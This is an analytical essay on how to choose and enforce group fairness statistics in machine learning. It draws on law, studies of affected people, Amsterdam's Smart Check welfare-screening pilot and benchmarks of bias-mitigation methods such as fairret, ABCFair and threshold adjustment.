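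Baumann and colleagues describe three alternatives to equality. Maximin, inspired by Rawls, counts only the worst-off group's utility. Prioritarianism adds up the groups' utilities but gives extra weight to the worst-off group. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum level and allows inequality above it. Suppose the lender could achieve equality only by lowering group A's average from 0.36 to 0.14. This change would count as an improvement under a parity criterion, although it helps nobody. It would make no difference under maximin and would count as worse under prioritarianism. Sufficientarianism would not require it if 0.14 was above the minimum.

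Making assumptions explicit is useful, but it does not show which ones are right. Buijsman argues that a theory should provide a decision and the reasons for it, and proposes following Rawls and focusing on the most vulnerable group and the measure that affects it most. That gives developers clearer guidance than a survey of moral theories, but only if they accept Rawls. Buijsman also discusses a method by Loi and Christen (2021) that does not require choosing one moral principle. It scores each model on six principles and weights the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. As Buijsman objects, nobody has a principled way to set the scores or the weights.

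### Who has the standing to choose

If the choice of statistic depends on values, it also depends on whose values are used. Mitchell and colleagues note that a decision system often serves conflicting goals, and that more data will not resolve the conflict. In criminal justice, one goal may be to detain fewer people before trial and another to protect the public. A defendant, a judge and a likely victim could agree on every prediction and still disagree about which kind of error is worse.

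*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion even for consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Consequentialists may disagree about how valuable each outcome is, how likely it is, and how much the distant future counts. Card and Smith find no way of valuing outcomes that everyone could accept and call the matter "inherently contested and political". They also show that the question changes with the decision maker. A bank executive must balance borrowers, employees and profits within the law, while a legislator setting rules for all banks must weigh the interests of the whole society and anticipate how banks will react.

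Knowing the context may not be enough to choose the right statistic. A bank's data scientist may know the lending business very well, but that knowledge gives the bank no special authority to decide how much harm a default does compared with a refusal. The practitioner's choice is easier to defend where a law or a public process has already settled that question, or where nobody seriously disputes the answer, as in cancer screening.

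### What the law fixes

US employment law comes close to prescribing a statistic. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, compare selection rates. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule uses the ratio of the two rates, but researchers sometimes misstate it. Makhlouf and colleagues, for example, describe it as making a difference of more than 20 percent illegal. An employer who hires 20 percent of men and 10 percent of women has a gap of only 10 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.5, which is well below four-fifths.

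A low ratio is also not illegal in itself. The employer can argue that the selection method is necessary for the job, and the dispute may then depend on whether another method would have worked as well with less inequality. *Fairness vs Performance* connects this legal search for a "less discriminatory alternative" with the trade-off between performance and fairness. ABCFair's way of comparing methods could supply evidence for such a search, as long as the chosen statistic is the legally relevant one.

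Makhlouf and colleagues observe that criteria based on unequal error rates had no legal framework behind them, while criteria based on unequal results did. An employer could therefore follow a guide that recommends equal opportunity and still have to justify its selection rates legally. The law can also restrict how an employer reaches parity, because using a person's race or sex in the decision may count as discrimination. *Fairness vs Performance* proves that the best trade-offs between performance and group fairness generally use a different threshold for each group. It also gives an example in which a training method produced such thresholds without access to the sensitive feature.

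Software now applies the four-fifths threshold to statistics other than hiring rates. Aequitas lets users set a tolerance of 0.8 for any of its disparity measures, and ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 then pass. In the lending example, the ratio of approval rates is 0.83 and passes, while the ratio of false omission rates is 0.53 and fails. The Guidelines give no reason to use the same threshold for false omission rates.

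New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, also uses selection rates. Employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate "impact ratios" each year and publish the results. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, a ratio calculated at the median may be a poor guide to who gets an interview.

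In April 2025 an executive order directed US agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for unequal results without proof of intent (disparate or adverse impact). Workers can still sue employers themselves under the employment discrimination statute, which the order did not repeal.

European law leaves the choice of statistic more open. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have proposed conditional demographic disparity as a standard measure for discrimination cases in the European Union. It compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the lending example, group B makes up 45 percent of approved applicants and 56 percent of rejected ones. In the earlier example where the approval rate depended only on having a steady job, group B makes up 43 percent of both the approved and the rejected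 applicants with steady jobs, and 67 percent of both among the rest, so the disparity disappears within each category. A court would still have to decide whether having a steady job is a legitimate reason for the difference.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. It does not specify which statistic to equalise. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

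### How experts and affected people choose

In practice, developers usually choose the statistic, and they seldom work through a guide's questions for each task. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, report that researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, but nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness rely on just one. Experts tend to favour metrics that are popular and easy to compute. They commonly set the limit at a ratio of 80 percent or a difference of 10 percent.

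Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to make these choices for a credit-rating model based on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records and 20 features. In individual sessions, the participants thought aloud as they used an interactive tool to select the features that mattered to them, match each with a metric, set a limit for unfairness and rank their choices.

Participants' choices differed from expert practice. They wanted to protect people on the basis of many features that the law does not cover, and they fitted the metric to the context rather than assuming one. Their limits varied but were stricter than usual, and some participants preferred to design their own criterion. These findings support using different statistics in different circumstances. They also cast doubt on whether a practitioner can identify the right one, since participants differed even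 though they were all looking at the same task.

How much people vary their choice of metric may depend on the options researchers give them. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study on predicting child maltreatment in which participants chose among only three group metrics and kept the same preference across different sensitive features.

In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, eighteen participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight existing metrics as illustrations and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes. Seeing the metrics may have influenced what participants came up with, although the researchers told them that the metrics were not meant to change their views, and a pilot had suggested no such effect.

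The samples in both studies are too small to show how common any view is among borrowers, and the follow-up recruited through a university's channels. The studies do show the range of criteria that people can produce with some help. One participant in the follow-up asked how often the model recognised good credit risks among foreign workers who had been late with past payments. This is a true positive rate for a narrow group, and it fits the linear-fractional form. Other criteria concerned the decision process, for which the tool offered rules such as giving gender no weight in the model. Equal results across groups would not show whether a model followed such a rule.

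## A chosen criterion in use: welfare screening in Amsterdam

From 2019 to 2023 the City of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Officials chose one fairness statistic, adjusted the model until groups were nearly equal on it, and then tried the model on real applicants. Outsiders rarely see such an attempt in detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists on how deployed public-sector systems behave. But Amsterdam gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The main figures come from the journalists' account of their methods, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published by Lighthouse Reports.

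### What the model predicted

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit, so a flag did not automatically lead to rejection. A wrong flag could still do harm, because investigations are stressful and can delay payments.

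The model scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, though it knew other features might correlate with them. The model flagged any application scoring above 0.56. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that could cover honest mistakes as well as fraud.

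Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the labels came from 3,400 past investigations by city employees. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The data covered only people who had already been chosen for investigation. More than 50 percent of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

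### Four statistics for the first model

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four statistics for this model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

| Statistic | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of the whole group | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
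| Wrong flags, as a share of the group's flags (false discovery rate) | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |

The false discovery rate is one minus precision, the statistic Northpointe defended. The model treated Dutch applicants worse on this measure, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The other three statistics show non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, but its size varies from one statistic to another.

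The figures also imply the base rates. If wrongly flagged applicants were 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.9 percent of those who did not warrant investigation, then about 40 percent of the group did not warrant it and 60 percent did. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47 percent for Dutch applicants. Both rates are close to the rate in the training data and far above 7 percent, so the table probably describes a sample with a much higher share of problem cases than the city's ordinary applications.

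### The city's choice

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

Buyl and colleagues don't include this statistic in their list of eight criteria, but it fits their linear-fractional form. With $f=1$ for a flag and $Y=1$ for an application that merits investigation, the functions are $\alpha_0 = 0$, $\beta_0 = 1-Y$, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0$. The numerator counts wrong flags and the denominator counts everyone in the group.

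The Aequitas fairness tree does include the statistic, under the name "False Positives/Group Size Parity". The City of Amsterdam reproduces the tree in its *Fairness Handbook* and recommends this statistic when information about the other cells of the confusion matrix is lacking. That is a real advantage in welfare screening. Investigating the flagged applicants is enough to count the wrong flags, while the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applicants had nothing wrong. (The *Handbook* is less reliable on other criteria. Its formula for equalized odds is actually the formula for precision.)

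The choice implies that every member of a group has an equal claim to be spared a wrongful investigation, including people whose applications do warrant one. But the model cannot wrongly flag an investigation-worthy applicant. Such applicants only enlarge the denominator, so the more of them a group has, the more often the model may flag everyone else in it:

$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

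Here $p$ is the group's base rate. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, whose base rate was 60 percent, would still have been 34 percent, against 26 percent for Dutch applicants. The model would have met the city's standard, yet among applicants with nothing wrong, those who were non-Dutch would have been 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as those who were Dutch.

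Another City of Amsterdam team used the same tree for a model that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals, and chose the false positive rate. The team reasoned that an investigation burdens a citizen and should happen only when necessary, so people who have done nothing wrong should all run the same risk of being investigated. That reasoning applies equally to welfare applicants.

Lighthouse Reports does not always distinguish clearly between the two statistics, which differ greatly. It writes that non-Dutch applicants were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly selected, a figure that comes from the ratio of the false positive shares (17.7 to 13.7). Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, non-Dutch people were 70 percent more likely to be flagged.

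### Reweighting the training data

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality. It reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. Cases that had warranted investigation counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if the person had a non-Western one. For cases that had not warranted investigation, the weighting was reversed. Reweighting weakens the link in the data between nationality and the label, so features that correlate with nationality affect the score less. It does not act directly on the false positive share, so the city had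 to measure that share again. It was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants.

Other gaps grew, including the one between the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A calculation with the first model's figures shows how this can happen. If the city had removed only wrong flags, until the non-Dutch false positive share was 13.7 percent, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen from 33 to 28 percent. The Dutch rate would have stayed at 40 percent, so the gap would have grown from 6 points to 12. The gap between full-time parents and people without children also widened. Parents had been more likely to get a wrong flag even before the reweighting, but a spokesperson later confirmed that the city had not checked for this.

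Better predictions can narrow several gaps at once. The incompatibility theorems do not rule this out, although Lighthouse Reports describes trade-offs between definitions of bias as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and concludes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. If better information had let the first model correctly flag 24 of every 100 Dutch applicants instead of 21, and wrongly flag 16 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants instead of 18, with everything else unchanged, all four gaps would have narrowed.

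| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | With better information |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18 points | 14 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 14 points |
| False positive share | 4 points | 2 points |

Reweighting these data made the model fairer by nationality but less fair to parents, though no theorem implies that fairer treatment by nationality must have this effect.

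### The pilot

Internal tests suggested that the reweighted model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city piloted it on nearly 1,600 live applications. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. (The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April–July, Lighthouse Reports to June–August.)

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The gaps between groups had also reversed, and now ran in the same direction as those of the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

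Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project, and screening went back to the caseworkers. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

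### Which failures the criterion explains

A different fairness statistic would not have prevented the excess flags. Lighthouse Reports attributes them to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible given the training data. Suppose half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, compared with 7 percent of real applications, and the two sets differed in no other way. The odds of a problem would be 1 to 1 in training and 7 to 93 in practice, so the model would overstate the odds by a factor of 13. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 9 percent chance of a problem, not 56 percent. To flag only applicants with at least a 56 percent chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but not necessarily the gaps between groups.

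The labels are a separate problem, since both the model and the fairness test relied on investigators' judgements and could inherit their bias.

The near-equality on the test data did not carry over to the live applicants, and the gaps reversed. Nobody has established why. The applicants may have changed, and chance may also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, a 22 percent difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18 percent of the men. The holiday-rental project also shows how much measured bias can depend on the sample. Open Research Amsterdam's *Part 3* reports that when the team mixed old and new cases before splitting the data, the average distance of the false positive rate ratios from parity fell from 0.40 to 0.16. The Smart Check figures are also uncertain because the city could not fully reproduce its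 earlier results when it reran the analysis for Lighthouse Reports.

The criterion would have had other weaknesses even with perfect labels and a stable population. It allows people who have done nothing wrong to face unequal risks of being flagged, and it does not limit the total number of wrong flags. A model that wrongly flagged 30 percent of every group would satisfy it, while one that wrongly flagged 3 percent of one group and 2 percent of another would fail.

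The city also had to decide which groups to compare. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave women with a migration background worse off. He argued that even if the city fixed that, the model might still treat migrant women in certain postal codes unfairly.

### The council that opposed the project

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead despite these objections. Open Research Amsterdam, the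 city's research platform, later published a short description of the project, in which it credited the council with "valuable input" but didn't mention that the council had opposed the experiment.

The council objected to the amount of suspicion, not just its distribution across groups. If the city flags 7 percent of applicants and 3 percent commit fraud, at least four of every seven flagged people have not committed fraud. Equalising wrong flags across groups would not change that. De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But it is reasonable to ask whether the screening is proportionate before choosing any statistic, and the city's fairness tests did not cover this.

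Others have since made similar objections, including Amnesty International, which called in June 2026 for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, according to van Trigt's article *Amnesty International* (2026) in a Dutch public-administration magazine. Procedural safeguards may not win over the people affected either. In a study described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly and left benefit recipients' basic opposition unchanged.

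Stopping the pilot did not remove bias from the screening, because the caseworkers' own process was biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that going back to that process was itself a decision with biased results. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

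## Benchmarks that compare methods under a chosen statistic

Amsterdam reweighted its training data to bring groups closer to parity. It could instead have changed how the model learned, or set a different threshold for each group. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) counts hundreds of mitigation methods from the past 15 years, so a practitioner who has chosen a statistic still has to choose a method. Benchmarks help by testing several methods on the same data.

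### Changing the data, the training or the thresholds

Preprocessing methods change the training data. They may reweight cases, as Amsterdam did, change the recorded outcomes, or alter the features so that they reveal less about a person's group. Defrance and colleagues point out that a company buying a finished model cannot use these methods, because it has no access to the training data. A supplier of corrected data also cannot guarantee that a model trained on it will be fair, because whoever trains the model may introduce new biases.

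Inprocessing methods change the training itself, often by adding a penalty for unfairness to the prediction error that training minimises.

Postprocessing methods change a model's output without changing the model, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. In the lending example, lowering the threshold for group B would add the 10 approvals needed for demographic parity and reduce overall accuracy from 75 to 74 percent. The lender does not have to retrain the model, but it needs to know every applicant's group when it decides. Getting this information is often impractical, and the law may forbid using it.

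### How fairret penalises unfairness

The fairret framework supplies penalties for use during training. A developer picks a statistic $\gamma$ and trains the model $h$, which outputs soft scores, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_Y(h) + \lambda R_\gamma(h).$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, and $R_\gamma(h)$ measures how far the model is from parity on the statistic. The developer sets the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. At zero the penalty has no effect, and higher values trade more accuracy for parity.

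Buyl and colleagues offer two kinds of penalty. One kind, the violation penalty, is based on the relative deviation of each group's statistic from its overall value. The Norm version combines these deviations into a single number, and the SmoothMax version approximates the largest one. Violation penalties are easy to interpret, but they give training little information about individuals. If a group's approval rate is too low, the penalty pushes all the scores in that group up in much the same way.

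A projection penalty first finds the set of fair scores closest to the model's current scores, then penalises the distance between the two sets, so some people's scores move more than others'. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first step has to run repeatedly during training, but Buyl and colleagues found that ten rounds of optimisation gave a reasonable approximation each time.

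Finding the closest fair scores is much easier if any mixture of two fair models is also fair. This holds when fairness means equal approval rates or equal true positive rates, but not when it means equal precision. If a lender has two models, each with equal precision in both groups, and tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which one to use, the resulting decisions can still have different precision in the two groups.

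| Approved applicants who repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Second model | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Coin toss (expected numbers) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Both models satisfy predictive parity, but the mixture has a 12-point gap in precision between the groups, because most of group A's approvals come from the more precise model and most of group B's come from the other.

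Buyl and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a target value $c$ in advance. If every group must have a precision of exactly $c$, the two models in the table cannot both qualify, and any mixture of models that do qualify has precision $c$ too. In terms of the four functions that define a linear-fractional statistic, multiplying out the denominator turns the requirement $\gamma(k;f) = c$ into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_k\big(\alpha_0 - c\,\alpha_1 + f(X)(\beta_0 - c\,\beta_1)\big)\big] = 0.$$

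This is a linear constraint on the model's output. For precision it simplifies to $\mathbb{E}[S_k f(X)(Y-c)] = 0$. If $c$ is the lending example's overall precision of 0.727, each approved repayer adds 0.273 to the group's total and each approved defaulter subtracts 0.727. The totals are +4.4 for group A and −4.4 for group B, and the constraint requires both to be zero.

However, fixing $c$ rules out models whose groups have equal precision at some other value. Buyl and colleagues reduce this problem by setting $c$ to the model's overall precision, which changes during training. They have no proof that the procedure converges, but report that it works well in practice.

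### Precision is harder to equalise than approval rates

Buyl and colleagues tested their penalties on four datasets covering bank marketing, credit cards, law school and income. They trained neural networks to equalise one of four statistics at a time (the positive rate, the true positive rate, precision, or the ratio between false positives and false negatives used in treatment equality) and repeated each run with ten random splits of the data. For comparison, they ran three existing methods that accept only one sensitive feature and aim only to make predictions independent of group.

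For the positive rate and the true positive rate, both kinds of penalty reduced the violation with little loss of AUROC, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Projection did better than SmoothMax. For precision and treatment equality, no method did well. SmoothMax never increased the violation, but the KL projection made both the violation and AUROC worse in most cases. Overfitting was partly responsible, since SmoothMax reduced the violation much more consistently on the training data than on the test data.

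Buyl and colleagues contrast this with a remark in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook that sufficiency, the family that includes predictive parity, "often comes for free". The two are easier to reconcile if the remark is about scores. Ordinary training tends to produce roughly calibrated scores, but decisions based on them can still fail predictive parity, as in the lending example.

Practitioners therefore have less choice of statistic in practice than in theory. Selection guides recommend predictive parity to some lenders and courts, but a developer who follows that advice may find no training penalty that reliably achieves it.

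### How ABCFair compares ten methods

ABCFair tests ten methods: four that change the data, five that change training and one that sets thresholds.

| Method | What it does | Statistics it can target | Output it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Repairer | Makes features less correlated with group | Positive rate | – |
| Label Flipping | Changes recorded outcomes | None in particular | – |
| Prevalence Sampling | Changes how often groups appear in the data | None in particular | – |
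| Learning Fair Representations | Replaces features with versions less correlated with group | Positive rate | Soft |
| Fairret Norm | Penalises the violation | All seven | Soft |
| Fairret KL projection | Penalises distance from the closest fair scores | All seven | Soft |
| LAFTR | Penalises internal representations from which a second network can guess the group | Equalized odds, accuracy | Soft |
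| Prejudice Remover | Adds a penalty for unfairness | Positive rate | Soft |
| Exponentiated Gradient | Retrains the model repeatedly on reweighted cases | Positive, true positive and false positive rates, accuracy | Hard |
| Error Parity | Sets a threshold for each group | Positive, true positive and false positive rates, equalized odds | Hard |

The seven statistics are the positive rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision, false omission rate, accuracy and F1-score. The benchmark measures all seven for every method, even though only the fairret penalties can target precision, the false omission rate or the F1-score, and only they can directly handle several sensitive features in parallel. Defrance and colleagues configure each method for the chosen statistic and group format where they can. Where they cannot, the comparison shows how well a method does at something it was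 not built for, which is still useful to practitioners because they care about the result.

For each dataset, all ten methods use the same type of neural network, with settings that suit the untreated model. Each method has a strength setting, like fairret's $\lambda$. The team tried several strengths with five random splits of the data, measured performance and violation on the test data, and averaged the results. For a violation limit $k$, the table shows the best performance among the strengths whose violation is below $k$, or a dash if no strength qualifies.

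Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) list the strength settings in the *Supplementary material* to ABCFair. For the main census task, they added settings by hand to fill gaps in the tables, bringing the total to between 7 and 11 per method. A dash therefore means that none of these settings met the limit, though a stronger one might have. Because the tables report the best test result, a method with more settings also has more chances to do well by luck. This matters little with a million records but could matter with a few hundred.

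By default, the software sets the limits at a quarter, a half and all of the untreated model's violation. These limits are convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to acceptable harm, because if the untreated model is very unfair, a method can meet the strictest limit and still be far from parity.

The supplement also describes six datasets, one with two sets of outcomes, which combine with seven statistics and two output types to give 98 possible tables. The main paper prints three, and a practitioner can generate the others with the published code. The supplement's formulas for the false positive rate and the F1-score contain misprints, so they are unsafe to copy into new code. For group A in the lending example, the false positive rate formula gives 100 percent instead of 30, and the F1-score formula divides by zero.

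### Results for public health insurance

The three printed tables concern ACSPublicCoverage, a task based on US census survey data. The model predicts whether a person has public health insurance, and the sensitive features are sex, age and race. The dataset contains 1.14 million records.

With soft scores, the untreated model had an AUROC of 81.2 percent. The KL projection kept that figure at every limit on demographic parity. Error Parity scored only about 69 percent, even at limits that the untreated model met or nearly met. Judged by this table alone, Error Parity looks like one of the worst methods.

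The low figure probably reflects the type of output more than performance lost by enforcing fairness. Error Parity produces yes-or-no decisions, which rank everyone it accepts equally. Its AUROC is therefore the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, however well the underlying scores ranked people.

The ranking of methods changes with hard decisions. The next table gives accuracy under limits on the demographic parity violation, with sex, age and race checked in parallel. The untreated model has an accuracy of 78.8 percent.

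| Limit on the violation | Error Parity | Exponentiated Gradient | Fairret KL projection | Label Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| 0.30 | 78.3% | 72.3% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 77.5% | 49.6% | – | – |

At the loosest limit, Error Parity and several other methods match the untreated model. At the two stricter limits, only Error Parity and Exponentiated Gradient qualify among the ten methods, and Error Parity is far more accurate. It loses 1.3 points of accuracy in getting its violation below 0.10. The KL projection, which lost nothing on soft scores, did not get its violation below 0.30 at any strength the team tried. A hospital that ranks patients by score and an agency that issues yes-or-no decisions would therefore choose different methods, even with the same data and the same fairness criterion.

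The violation also depends on which type of output is measured. For parallel groups, the untreated model's violation is 0.17 on soft scores and 0.50 on hard decisions.

Preprocessing methods had trouble meeting strict limits. With soft scores and more than two groups, Learning Fair Representations met limits that the other three could not, but its AUROC was only 63 percent. LAFTR and Prejudice Remover cannot target equal opportunity directly, but under some limits both reduced violations of it with a modest loss of performance. Defrance and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods address bias at a "deeper" level, but equal opportunity and demographic parity could also happen to be correlated in these data.

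The preprint reports the untreated model's demographic parity violation on hard decisions as 0.31 for intersectional groups and 0.50 for parallel groups. One of these figures must be wrong, because the parallel violation can never be larger than the intersectional one. Swapping them would not fit the rest of the table. If the intersectional violation were 0.50, methods at their weakest settings, which barely change the model, should easily meet a limit of 0.75, but most do not. The true intersectional violation is probably above 0.75. The 0.31 may be a copying error, since the same number appears as the intersectional violation for equal opportunity on soft scores.

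### When the recorded outcomes are biased

In the accuracy figures above, a prediction counts as right if it matches the record. If the records contain label bias, meaning systematic errors that differ between groups, a model can lose measured accuracy by correcting the bias.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of each are qualified. A prejudiced manager recorded all 60 qualified men as qualified, but only 40 of the qualified women. One model reproduces these records, while another selects the people who are actually qualified.

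| | Model that matches the records | Model that selects qualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women selected | 60 and 40 | 60 and 60 |
| Accuracy on the manager's records | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on true qualifications | 90% | 100% |

With demographic parity, accuracy appears to be 10 points lower when measured against the manager's records, but it is 10 points higher when measured against true qualifications. The first model also satisfies equal opportunity on the manager's records, although it selects all the qualified men and only two-thirds of the qualified women.

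To test this with real people, researchers need a dual-label dataset, which has both a biased and a less biased record of each outcome. Defrance and colleagues use one called SchoolPerformance, which covers 856 students. The less biased labels are the students' actual school results. Volunteers created the biased labels by guessing whether each student would succeed, based on some of the student's characteristics. The team trained each method on the guesses and measured its accuracy separately against held-out guesses and actual results. The sensitive features were the student's sex and the parents' education.

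Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, as in most earlier benchmarks, but more accurate when measured against actual results. The methods that had looked best in the first comparison did worse in the second. These findings agree with earlier theory and with experiments on synthetic data. They also undermine the common practice of ranking methods by how little accuracy they lose, because if a benchmark's labels are biased, the method that loses the least accuracy against those labels may simply be the one that preserves the most bias.

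But this finding comes from one small dataset, and from volunteers' guesses in an experiment rather than a school's decisions. The guesses may also differ from the students' actual results for reasons unrelated to prejudice, since the volunteers saw only part of the information. The actual results are not free of bias either, as Defrance and colleagues acknowledge. A student whom teachers treat unfairly may do worse at school, and this will appear in the results as the student's own failure.

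Less biased labels also may not reverse the trade-off between demographic parity and accuracy. In the job example, suppose only 45 women were qualified, of whom the manager recorded 40. The model that matches the records would make 5 mistakes about who was qualified, while one that selected 60 women to achieve parity would make 15. Demographic parity would then reduce accuracy whether we measured it against the manager's records or against the women's true qualifications. Whether the trade-off reverses depends on how much of the recorded difference between groups comes from errors in the records.

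Defrance and colleagues say that the census data have no label bias, though they contain other biases. The school result therefore doesn't justify dismissing the 1.3 percentage points of accuracy that Error Parity lost on health insurance. If the insurance records are right, the model made about 13 more mistakes for every 1,000 people.

### One accurate model and a threshold for each group

Error Parity's strong results with hard decisions are consistent with a much larger comparison by its creators, Cruz and Hardt (2023). *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* examines whether more elaborate methods had improved on group thresholds, a method proposed in 2016 for equalising error rates. It identifies two reasons why earlier comparisons may have been misleading. Some compared methods that started from different underlying models, so a method could win because its model predicted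 better. Others required exact equality from thresholds but only approximate equality from rival methods.

Cruz and Hardt use "unprocessing", which removes a model's fairness adjustment so that its underlying scores can be compared with another model's on equal terms. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 82 percent and a fairness violation of 0.30, while another, trained with a fairness penalty, has 79 percent and 0.05. Neither is clearly better. Cruz and Hardt would take the second model's scores and set the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rose only to 80 percent, the first model would have the better scores. They would then set a separate threshold for each group on the first model to reduce its violation to 0.05. If its accuracy was then, say, 80 percent, it would be more accurate than the second model was at the same level of fairness.

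"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compares 11,000 models, 1,000 for each of 11 test scenarios drawn from five census tasks and a survey of medical spending. The models combine four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods, with 50 random settings for each combination. In each scenario, validation data were used to find the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, which resets group thresholds to maximize accuracy without a fairness constraint. That model's group thresholds were then adjusted to meet each permitted level of fairness violation. On separate test data, the resulting models matched or beat all the others within the margin of error, so adjusting the thresholds of one accurate model was enough to reach the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in each scenario.

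Theory had suggested this result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, setting thresholds on them gives close to the best possible result under equalized odds. Gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, does very well on tabular data, and the most accurate model on all five census tasks used it.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from combining gradient boosting with one of the other fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt conclude that such methods can help by producing better scores. They suggest extra computation may be one reason, since some fairness methods take far longer to train. Exponentiated Gradient, for example, took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

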